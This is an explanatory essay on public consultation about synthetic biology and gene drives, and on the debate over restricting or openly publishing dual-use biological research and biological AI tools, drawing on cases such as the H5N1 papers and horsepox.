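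For its *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (2010), the agency TNS-BMRB first interviewed 41 people with a professional interest in the field, including scientists, regulators, insurers, campaigners and religious representatives. It then recruited 160 members of the public in London, Newcastle, Edinburgh and North Wales, using quotas for sex, age and social class. Some groups consisted of people with particularly strong or weak environmental views, or with high or low involvement in their communities.

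Each participant was invited to three workshops. The first covered science in general and introduced synthetic biology. Before the second, participants discussed the subject with friends, looked at a list of websites and thought about what scientists most needed to consider. At the workshop, they heard from scientists and social scientists and discussed funding and regulation. The third covered possible uses, such as a malaria drug, biofuels, modified crops and microbes that clean up pollution.

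Participants found the field both exciting and scary. They hoped it would help with disease, energy and climate change, and most did not want to stop it. They were comfortable with using engineered organisms inside a factory to make a drug, but much less so with releasing them into the environment. They also doubted that regulators could keep up. Their main concerns came down to five questions for scientists:

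- What is the research for?
- Why do these scientists want to do it?
- What do they stand to gain?
- What other effects will it have?
- How can they be sure they are right?

Only the last two are about risk in the usual sense. The others concern motives and aims, which the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had left off their agenda. Participants suspected that pressure to publish encouraged researchers to stress the benefits and take shortcuts. They also noticed that scientists called their own work routine but the field transformative, which made it seem that no individual was responsible for the transformation.

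The participants wanted the councils to judge research on more than technical merit. For certain grant applications, they wanted members of the public, ethicists and social scientists to help shape the ideas.

In *Synthetic biology dialogue*, an independent evaluation, Grant and Gardiner (2011) looked for effects some months after the report came out and identified four. The councils took public concerns about regulation to the government's chief scientific adviser. EPSRC used the findings in its existing work on responsible innovation. BBSRC started to review how it handled ethics in grant applications, and the councils proposed a study of what earlier dialogues had in common. Grant and Gardiner thought it arguable whether all of these counted as influence on policy, and one interviewee could not think of "a single policy that has changed because of it".

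BBSRC and EPSRC's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (2013), a progress report, described further changes. BBSRC now required every applicant to consider ethical and social issues when applying for money, rather than later. It had also built the five questions into a training course. It had looked into having members of the public help design the new grant procedures, but decided that this was not practical at the time. Participants had asked for a part in funding decisions, but BBSRC instead required scientists to give the issues more thought on their own.

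| | "GM Nation?" | Synthetic biology dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After years of dispute, shortly before a decision on commercial growing | Before most products existed |
| Members of the public | About 20,000 at open meetings, 77 in closed groups | 160 recruited, 129 at the last workshop |
| Time given | One meeting or more; closed groups met twice | About 13 hours over three workshops |
| Cost | Budget of £500,000 | Over £400,000, according to one interviewee |
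| Main finding | Unease and little support for early commercial growing | Support with conditions |
| Main effect | Little visible influence on the decision | Changes to grant procedures and training |

The GM meetings worked out at about £25 per attendee, and the dialogue at about £2,500 per person recruited. The comparison is rough because both totals include other spending, but it illustrates the trade-off between reaching many people and giving a few people time to think.

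Timing also mattered. "GM Nation?" addressed a definite decision, but ministers had other evidence to weigh and the two sides had already formed. The dialogue met less resistance, perhaps because little was at stake yet. There was no product to approve or refuse, and the councils could respond by changing their own procedures.

### Fear of a fearful public

Marris spent five years working among synthetic biologists and sat on official committees. She concluded that the institutions promoting the field consulted the public mainly because they were afraid of it. She calls this "synbiophobia-phobia", meaning fear of the public's fear of synthetic biology. The word adapts "nanophobia-phobia", the Dutch scholar Arie Rip's term for the same anxiety among nanotechnologists.

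Her evidence includes EPSRC's planning. In 2009, the year it commissioned the dialogue, the council listed "public perceptions and fears" as the main threat to synthetic biology. It warned that they might obstruct research, as they had with GM crops, and mentioned public engagement in the next sentence. An American research centre offered its scientists communication training on the grounds that public attitudes could have a "serious dampening effect" on their work.

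According to Marris, this fear affected how the institutions interpreted the public dialogue. Organisers had participants vote electronically at the start and end of the day on whether various uses were morally acceptable or risky, and everyone in the room could watch the results change. Officials then treated the dialogue as an opinion survey, and BBSRC's press release announced that most people supported the research with conditions. The institutions interpreted those conditions as a request for stronger safety rules and more attention to ethics. Scientists responded to the questions about motives by advertising grander benefits to society. Marris thinks this makes matters worse, since people were partly reacting to how rarely scientists mentioned commercial aims.

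She had a similar experience when she and a colleague, Jane Calvert, helped write a national plan for synthetic biology, published in 2012. Officials asked them for a chapter called "Acceptability". The two persuaded the group to call it "Responsible Research and Innovation" and to argue that safety alone would not win public support. In the final layout, their text appeared under the subheading "Public acceptability". Marris has since written about how the planning process narrowed what they contributed.

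Marris's account is that of a participant who lost some of the arguments. It does not measure how many scientists shared the fear, and she credits the field with engaging outsiders earlier than other fields had. Mixed motives need not spoil a consultation either, since BBSRC changed its application process whatever its reasons for holding the dialogue. Her stronger point is that organisers let participants discuss how to manage synthetic biology but presented its promised benefits as background facts. Nobody asked whether a cheaper malaria drug made by engineered yeast would do more good than spending the money on community health care.

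Levidow (2022) questions the assumption that state-sponsored consultations on farm biotechnology promote democracy. He counts protests, boycotts and mass meetings as public participation too, and in these the organisers chose their own questions.

### Planning gene drives in the open

A parent normally passes any one version of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, in some designs to nearly 100%. It can therefore spread a genetic change through a wild population even if the change doesn't benefit the animals. Scientists hope to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive rodents.

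Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later helped write the warning about mirror life, was among the first to see that the gene-editing tool CRISPR would make such drives much easier to build. He and his colleagues published the idea in 2014, before anyone had reported a working example, and called for public discussion and a review of the regulations.

Esvelt argues that the public should have a voice in decisions about gene drive experiments before they begin. If a few animals carrying a self-spreading gene drive escaped, they might alter their species far beyond the laboratory. The decision to build the drive can therefore affect people who never agreed to it. Researchers usually keep their plans private so that rivals cannot publish first, but this also hides the plans from the people who could be affected and from colleagues who might notice a mistake.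 Esvelt wants scientists in this field to disclose their proposals in advance. He thinks the risk that disclosure would help someone misuse a drive is fairly small, because drives need many generations to spread and other scientists can detect and counter them.

Esvelt tried this approach on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts where Lyme disease is common. Ticks there often pick up the infection from white-footed mice. From 2016 his team held public meetings about releasing mice engineered to resist the infection, before it had made any. *Mice Against Ticks* (2019), by Buchthal, Evans and colleagues including Esvelt, reports that discussions with residents led the team to use only DNA from white-footed mice if possible. That excluded a gene drive, which needs genes from bacteria, so the team planned instead to release large numbers of resistant mice in spring, when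 the wild population is low. Residents also identified possible ecological effects that the scientists had not thought of.

Here consultation changed the project's design, which did not happen in either British exercise. But the conditions were unusually good, because the islands are small, their residents know the disease well, and it was fairly clear whose agreement the team needed. That would be less clear for a mosquito gene drive that could spread across several African countries. Esvelt still chose the problem and proposed the kind of solution, much as the organisers did at Asilomar.

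### Whether participants represent anyone else

Critics of the "GM Nation?" debate said it had measured the views of activists. Britain's biotechnology industry association claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the response forms, McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the claim.

The evaluators could check the critics' claim because they had commissioned the MORI survey immediately after the debate, using questions from the debate's feedback form. MORI found that 36 per cent of people opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. The critics were therefore right that participants were more hostile than the country, but wrong if they meant that activists had invented the unease, since opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one and 85 per cent of people thought too little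 was known about the long-term effects on health.

The organisers had weakened their case by presenting the 77 people in the closed groups as a control on the open meetings. After two researchers challenged this in a letter to *Nature*, the organisers put less emphasis on the comparison and more on how views in the groups had developed. Pidgeon (2004), one of the evaluators, warned against confusing "stakeholders" with "the public", and thought organisers had to balance open access and deliberation against representation.

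The synthetic biology dialogue dealt with this better by recruiting people to quotas, though it lost 31 of its 160 recruits by the last workshop. A group of that size cannot measure national opinion, but it can show which questions ordinary people ask when they have time to think. For that purpose, a varied group matters more than a large one. The seven residents on the Cambridge review board in 1976 were not a statistical sample either, and their authority came from the evidence they had heard and the council that appointed them.

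### Opinions about something most people have never heard of

Upstream engagement asks people about a subject they may be meeting for the first time. The UK government's *Engineering biology public trust survey findings* (2024) describes a survey of 3,000 adults that the polling company Deltapoll ran online in August 2024. Of these, 61 per cent had never heard of engineering biology, and another 24 per cent had heard of it but could not explain it. Only 11 per cent said they could explain it even partially, and Deltapoll did not test whether they could. Awareness in the whole population may be lower, since the survey reached only people who had signed up to answer questions online.

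After reading short explanations, between 78 and 86 per cent of respondents thought each of five uses would be useful. Comfort ranged from 63 per cent for farming and food to 79 per cent for recycling natural waste. These figures would be a poor basis for policy, because respondents had just read a few lines about a possible benefit, and 67 per cent agreed that more information would change their opinion about buying or using the products.

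Other evidence suggests that such opinions change easily. In MORI's surveys, opposition to GM food fell from 56 per cent in February 2003 to 36 per cent that summer. Support hardly changed, and most of the shift was to "neither" and "don't know". Grant and Gardiner interviewed six members of the public several months after the synthetic biology dialogue and found that the shifts in attitude seemed to have faded. Six people are too few to establish much, but a commitment made after one weekend's discussion is a weak basis for a decision that will last decades.

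Defenders of early engagement can reply that people's questions about a technology change less than their verdicts on it. TNS-BMRB noted that 1990s research on attitudes to GM crops had found similar concerns about who was driving the technology, why, and what they might have overlooked. This is reasonable evidence, but the two studies were not fully independent, because one of the scholars behind the earlier research also advised on the dialogue. The Deltapoll survey supports this on at least one point. Few respondents knew the subject, but 62 per cent thought the public should have a say over its uses, while 13 per cent disagreed. A smaller share, 45 per cent, thought the government was best placed to decide.

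Unstable opinions are therefore a good reason not to treat an early consultation as a vote, and to repeat it as products appear. The councils knew this in principle, but Grant and Gardiner found that the councils were looking to researchers to continue the conversation, while researchers were waiting for the councils to lead it.

### When nobody acts on the results

Participants in the synthetic biology dialogue worried that the councils would ignore them, and many people at the GM meetings had suspected the same of the government. The Open University's account of "GM Nation?" describes cynicism among participants, some of whom thought the government had already made up its mind. The record partly supports these suspicions. A consultation that changes nothing may do more harm than none, because people give up their time and then learn that it made no difference.

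A government cannot simply promise to follow the results of a public debate, though. Ministers answer to Parliament and to voters who did not attend, and it would be odd to let 20,000 self-selected people overrule them. But a debate's sponsor can state beforehand which decision is still open and how it will use the results, and explain afterwards what it rejected and why. Rowe and colleagues judged the GM debate partly on whether it had a clearly defined task and a genuine effect on policy.

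The city council in Cambridge came close to this. Its residents' board advised on a specific decision, and the council acted on the advice. The research councils did part of it. In their reply to the dialogue, BBSRC and EPSRC (2010) grouped their promises under five headings, and three years later they reported what they had done under the same headings. Participants could look up the idea of involving the public in grant procedures and read that BBSRC had considered it and turned it down.

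## The case for restricting technical detail

The residents of Nantucket and the British volunteers did not need a gene sequence to discuss what a technology was for. Researchers can therefore involve the public early and still withhold the few details that would most help someone start an epidemic.

### Why some people would hold details back

A scientist who publishes a dangerous method cannot take it back. The online archive arXiv receives about 20,000 papers a month and posts them before peer review. Steinn Sigurðsson, who works with arXiv, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) that the archive sometimes corrects or removes a paper, but "the content is forever" because others copy it at once. Removing a paper can also draw attention to it.

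Sean Ekins, who runs a drug discovery company, told the workshop that he and his colleagues had tested whether their AI model could design molecules resembling known chemical weapons. They did this for a conference talk, but an article about the exercise went online by mistake and stayed there for a month. People who wanted help designing such weapons later contacted Ekins, who refused. He said he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences.

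In a few fields the possible harm is also enormous. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people. If a team published a method for making such a virus spread more easily, even a small chance of helping someone cause a pandemic might outweigh a likely but modest benefit. This reasoning is weaker during an outbreak, when vaccine makers may need the same data immediately.

Publishing technical detail can also lead to accidental harm. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) points out that a detailed protocol helps people attempt dangerous work without the right training or facilities. Well-equipped laboratories have accidents too. In 2003 and 2004, six people caught the SARS virus in incidents at three laboratories. When more laboratories repeat an experiment, there are more chances for a pathogen to escape.

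Scientists also have personal reasons to publish. They win jobs and prizes by being first, and a researcher who keeps a dangerous finding quiet may lose the credit to a rival. Some journals award badges to papers that share their data openly. Smith and Sandbrink note that a paper can still earn a badge if it withholds personal data, but the rules include no explicit exception for data that pose a security risk.

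Smith and Sandbrink would restrict only a small, dangerous part of biological research. In most of the field, they expect openness to improve defences against disease. Physicists have worked under much wider restrictions. From 1946, American law treated all information about nuclear weapons as restricted until the government declassified it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even scientists who did not care about credit would publish dangerous results too often if each team decided alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

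Suppose that ten groups make the same discovery, and that publishing it would do more harm than good even if only one group did so. Each group carefully and independently judges whether the result is safe to publish, and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent.

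| Number of groups | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99% |

Even if better judgement halved each of the ten groups' error rates to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of them published would still be 40 per cent.

Bostrom and his colleagues state the problem more generally. Publication has a true value, V*, which is negative if it would do net harm. Each group estimates this value with a random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, each group publishes with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the chance that the error is smaller than x. With N groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, each group has about a 16 per cent chance of publishing. With four groups, the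 chance that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent.

The most optimistic group makes the decision for all of them, so the problem can arise even if no group is reckless or biased. Auctions have the same problem, since the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win it and pay too much.

The usual example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy kept the public from scrutinising nuclear policy, and that this harm outweighed any help their article might give other countries. Whether or not they were right, their decision overrode the judgement of everyone who had stayed silent.

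Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups could pool what they know or decide by majority. If the ten groups in the example published only when at least six of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall from 65 per cent to about 1 in 7,000. A group that cannot consult the others can still be more cautious than its own estimate suggests. In one version of the model, a group that knows it is one of four should publish only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They cite the pause that American biologists agreed to in 1974, before the Asilomar conference, as a real example of a joint decision.

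The 65 per cent figure depends on assumptions that are often false. Groups in the same field read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance that any of them published would be 10 per cent, however many there were. Another assumption is that publication is harmful. When it is beneficial, having many groups is an advantage, because one of them will probably publish even if others are too timid. Voting on whether to publish can also be difficult, because a team may have to reveal its discovery to find out who else should vote.

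Bostrom and his colleagues admit that history may not favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Much scientific progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasises this concession. The reply is persuasive about whistleblowers and unpopular theories, where a mistaken person usually does limited damage. It is less persuasive about a method for making a virus more contagious, because the harm from a single mistake could outweigh the benefits of many successes.

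### The 1918 influenza virus

In October 2005, scientists published the complete genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus in *Nature*. A companion paper in *Science* described how US government researchers had used the sequence to recreate the virus and had infected mice with it. Von Bubnoff reported in *Nature* at the time that some scientists praised the work for what it revealed about a deadly strain, while critics feared it might trigger a new pandemic.

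*Science* had consulted the heads of three federal health bodies, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the US health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted at the last minute that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) also look at the paper. The government had recently set up this panel of outside experts to advise it on research that people might misuse. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that these late concerns nearly stopped publication, but the board approved it and both papers appeared in full.

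Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said afterwards that he would have published the paper regardless of the board's decision. A presidential directive left research unrestricted unless the government classified it, and the government had not classified this work. The review therefore provided a second opinion but did not restrict publication, and it could not have done so without Kennedy's consent.

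The board weighed the risk in 2005, when few laboratories could build a virus from a published sequence. Smith and Sandbrink observe that the potential for misuse of this sequence has grown as more people gain access to the necessary techniques. The board's approval may have been correct at the time, but nobody can reverse it now that conditions have changed. This is the best reason to count irreversibility as a separate drawback of publication.

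### The bird flu papers

Six years later the same board considered two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had each led a team that altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how influenza spreads in people. The two scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic on its own.

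By then, Fouchier had told an influenza conference about his result and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts. Anyone who read the news knew that such a virus was possible, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard, so the board could protect only the instructions for making it.

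The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity voted unanimously against publishing two H5N1 studies in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the experiments. The US government accepted this advice and passed it to *Science* and *Nature* in December 2011. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. The government also promised to find a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and the journals agreed to the cuts on condition that it did.

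In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. They extended it several times, and it lasted a year. The pause did not settle what to do with the results of experiments already completed.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It now unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. Members voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The board still saw a potential for misuse but said the additional information had changed its view of the balance of risks and benefits, the medical news site MDedge reported.

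Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, criticised the review in a letter to NIH, which had funded both studies. He also said the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions. NIH replied that it had planned the meeting to give the new data the most rigorous review possible, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

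The restriction failed for several practical reasons. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board could only give advice. The board also depended on the journals' cooperation. The government had not built a system for sharing the missing details by the time the board met again, so the choice was close to all or nothing. Fouchier also worked in the Netherlands, under different laws. He at first planned to publish without the export licence that the Dutch government required, but he later applied for one and received it.

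The episode delayed the papers by several months, which the researchers used to clarify them. It does not show whether omitting methods would have stopped a hostile reader, because the journals never printed the shortened versions. The dispute had a larger effect on which experiments the United States funded. In March 2012, the government began requiring risk reviews of federally funded work with 15 dangerous agents and toxins if the work might have any of seven effects, such as making them spread more easily. A year later, the US health department adopted seven conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's. One was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. Epstein considers this condition the most important, since there is little point in creating a new danger to prepare for it.

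Reviewing an experiment before it starts avoids many of the problems of redacting a finished paper. But policies requiring such review have covered only government-funded research, and they can also impede useful work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that scientists know too little about the H5N1 viruses now infecting birds and cows, partly because they have been so hard to study.

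### Botulinum toxin and horsepox

A smaller case in 2013 went better. Scientists at California's public health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in a baby with botulism. They believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. After the scientists and journal editors consulted several branches of the US government, the journal published two papers on the discovery without the toxin's gene sequence, online that October and in print in 2014.

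This restriction held until other government scientists tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it after all. The sequence then became public. It had been relatively easy to withhold because one laboratory had found the strain, its own scientists wanted to keep the sequence secret, and everyone knew what would have to change before they released it. In the bird flu dispute, two teams in different countries wanted to publish, and nobody had said when the restriction would end. Still, the botulinum secret had to last only about a year, and there is no sign that anyone tried hard to discover it.

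The horsepox case shows that one journal's caution achieves little if other journals don't share it. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. The company that supported the work hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics worried that the same approach would help someone recreate smallpox itself, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Evans thought governments needed to accept that this was now possible and prepare for it.

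Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and journalists reported it in 2017. Two journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS ONE* sent it to its committee on dual-use research, which judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The journal published it in January 2018. Nobody had the authority to stop publication, and if *PLOS ONE* had rejected the paper, the authors would have tried a fourth journal.

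A month later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gregory Lewis asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. It fits the model in one respect, since one acceptance was enough for publication despite two refusals. But it was a curse only if publication did net harm, which the two sides disagreed about. Evans could also argue that the news had already revealed the most important fact, that someone had succeeded, although the paper added the details of how.

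Editors have had to make such decisions with little guidance. In 2003 a group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content but set no common standard for what to remove. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described two other cases to the workshop. An editor at *Science* consulted experts and federal law enforcement, then limited what a paper on gene drives revealed. An editor at *Nature* considered the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and left it intact. Oye thought this was "not a bad way of doing it" as long as the editors and authors are trustworthy.

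### Sharing details with checked readers

If a journal can only print or delete a sensitive detail, either choice will disappoint someone. Smith and Sandbrink propose separating the paper from the code, data and protocols behind it. Everyone could read the findings, but the riskiest material would be kept in a repository where access depends on who is asking and why. Peer reviewers could examine this material before publication, and other researchers could cite a public description of it in the repository, so the scientists who produced it would still get credit.

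Medical researchers already work with restricted access to sensitive data. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which provides British general practice records, screens applicants and reviews their research plans before granting access. Under a stricter arrangement, researchers send code to the data holder, which runs it and returns the results without showing them the data. Developers can also keep a program on their own computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API). They can then monitor how people use the program and refuse some requests. Smith and Sandbrink cite OpenAI's cautious release of its language model GPT-3 as a precedent.

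These controls do little if authors can publish the same material elsewhere. Smith and Sandbrink examined the policies of three preprint servers, the websites where scientists post papers before peer review. bioRxiv and medRxiv said they screened for security or health risks, but arXiv's description of its screening did not mention such risks. At least one paper that bioRxiv had rejected over public health concerns later appeared on arXiv. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that if one server flags a paper, the others should refuse it until experts have reviewed it. An agreement among the few large servers is more realistic than one among thousands of journals.

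Advocates of restricting technical detail would prefer to catch problems before research begins. Some journals already review a study's plan at that stage and promise to publish the results whatever they are. Biosecurity experts could review the plan at the same time and recommend safer methods or advise against the study. This works best when scientists know in advance what they will do, but much of the worrying research is exploratory.

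Restricted access can also hide bad science. A researcher who invented data could cite security as a reason not to share it. Smith and Sandbrink therefore want independent verification of whatever researchers withhold. They also acknowledge that researchers have found some existing controls on genetic data needlessly difficult, and that judging applicants by their institution's reputation would disadvantage scientists in poorer countries.

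### Grading biological data by risk

AI has made the question of whether to restrict data more pressing. A table of measurements that a person would struggle to interpret may be ideal for training a model to predict how a virus will behave. More than 100 researchers at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting endorsed controls on data to prevent such uses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify data by what an AI model could learn from them. The proposal also appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

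| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as how easily a virus spreads or resists treatment, for families likely to infect people |
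| 4 | What makes a virus more dangerous than its natural form, for families likely to cause human pandemics |

Data at level 0 would stay completely open, and controls would tighten at each higher level. At the lower levels, a database might verify users' identities, record who downloads what and limit how much they can take. It could also plant false entries that no legitimate project would need and that would trigger an alarm when opened. The most sensitive data would stay in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where approved scientists can run analyses but can take out only results that have been checked. English researchers already study health records this way, although nobody has shown that it works for training large AI models.

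Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data, because controls cannot make public data secret again. They would also lift the rules for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when quick sharing matters most. This partly answers the complaint that restrictions slow down vaccine makers.

At its higher levels, the scheme treats laboratory measurements of what a virus does as more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, on the assumption that a model cannot easily work out the virus's behaviour from the sequence. That assumption may prove wrong, since some models already predict aspects of a virus's behaviour from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the scheme if models learned to do this well, and they call the levels hypotheses to test.

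Some developers have already left risky data out of their models. Evo 2's training data includes DNA from across the living world but excludes the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, including people. As a result, the model performed poorly on tests involving human viruses. The company EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins from the training data for its model ESM3, with a similar result. Leaving data out offers only limited protection, because someone with the missing data and enough skill may be able to restore part of the lost ability.

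Exclusion also affects people with good intentions. At a session recorded in the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said that many researchers use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines, and that removing these abilities made the tool less valuable to them. The company called its approach cautious and said it would keep reconsidering it for later models. Other developers think the benefits justify leaving biological models fully open.

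### Managed access to biological tools

A developer can instead keep a model's abilities and control who uses them. Carter and Butchello (2026) set out a scheme for this in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. They drew on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Their scheme has four levels of risk, and they consider it safer to give users access through an API than to give them the model itself.

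| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that the immune system does not block it | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
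| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Someone who wants the full version of a level 2 tool would have to confirm an email address and an institution. At level 3 the developer might also check an identity document, make a video call and look up the person's publications. At level 4 the developer would ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant, and might contact a colleague. Companies that sell DNA make similar checks on their customers, but are stricter about the most dangerous orders.

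Carter and Butchello would release only level 1 tools fully and openly. Anyone who downloads a complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot retrieve it. Providing access through an API avoids these problems. It can also widen access, since many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run a large model.

The scheme depends on judging both tools and people, but developers have no agreed method for either. A young company or a university in a poor country may look less legitimate than a famous institute, so several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria. One thought a person should make the decision rather than an automated check. When a grant ends, university teams may also lose the staff who handle applications. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that would do this work for many developers.

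A study led by Microsoft has put managed access into practice. Companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens, and may refuse a dangerous order. Microsoft worked with Twist Bioscience, which is one of these companies, and others to test whether AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that this screening would miss them. The tools could get redesigned proteins past some screening systems, and the researchers worked on ways to fix this weakness.

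The team then had to decide what to publish. The companies needed to know about the weakness, but the test data could have helped someone to exploit it. *Science* published the study in 2025, but the sensitive data and tools are available only through a tiered access scheme that Microsoft set up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. The bird flu dispute had lacked a working way like this to give withheld details to people with a good reason to see them. The scheme is too recent for anyone to know whether it will keep the data from people who would misuse it, or whether it will obstruct people with a legitimate need.

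James Diggans of Twist Bioscience described the review before publication at the National Academies workshop. Reviewers disagreed widely about what was dangerous, and nobody could settle this by making the proteins and testing them as weapons. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the authors removed information until everyone was satisfied. Diggans wanted clearer norms for what counts as a significant hazard. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* similarly recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on criteria for redaction.

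Bostrom and his colleagues anticipated this problem, since their model also covers cases in which any one person can block an action. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless detail, and the authors remove whatever anyone objects to, they will remove that detail about 65 per cent of the time.

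## The case for publishing openly

When a cautious reviewer deletes a harmless detail, other scientists can no longer check it or use it. Supporters of open publication think people underestimate this loss because they never see it. Newspapers would report the misuse of a published method, but nobody hears about the mistake an outsider would have spotted or the treatment an unknown laboratory would have found.

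Outsiders catch errors partly because they do not share a team's assumptions. In the botulinum case, scientists outside the original team found an antitoxin that worked. The sequence was still secret at the time, so the case supports outside checking more clearly than it supports publication.

Open publication also reaches people who can help develop defences but whom nobody would have thought to invite. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online. Vaccine makers in several countries started work within days, and British regulators authorised a vaccine that December. One of its developers, BioNTech, was a German company then known mainly for cancer research, so a committee deciding who could see the genome might well have left it out.

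Open release also avoids the bias towards famous institutions that managed access can introduce. In October 2026 OpenAI released a biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, only to organisations that could show a legitimate mission, a credible use and proper governance, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* reports a worry that badly designed safeguards would hold back researchers with few resources, who rely on open-source software to study disease. Rosetta Commons is a network of laboratories that develop protein-design software, so its members have a stake in the debate.

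Bostrom's list of information hazards supplies much of the case for restriction. Yet in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he judged that the short-term effects of more openness would be mostly good for society, while the longer-term effects were complex.

### Shared parts and student teams

Synthetic biologists have had a strong habit of sharing since the field's early days. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tessa Alexanian and Janvi Ahuja on Synthethic Biology and GCBRs*, Alexanian, a safety and security officer at the iGEM Foundation, traces the field's origins to around 2001, when engineers thought the way genes switch one another on and off resembled an electronic circuit.

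Engineers use standard screws rather than designing each one from scratch, and synthetic biology needed a similar stock of standard parts. The Registry of Standard Biological Parts, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, catalogues pieces of DNA that each do a simple job, such as turning a gene on or making a cell glow. Its founders gave the pieces standard ends so that people could join them together.

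The registry grew alongside iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition. Student teams take parts from the registry, build an organism that does something new, and document the parts they make so later teams can use them. The competition has produced more than 3,000 projects, and two well-known biotechnology companies, Ginkgo Bioworks and Benchling, came out of it.

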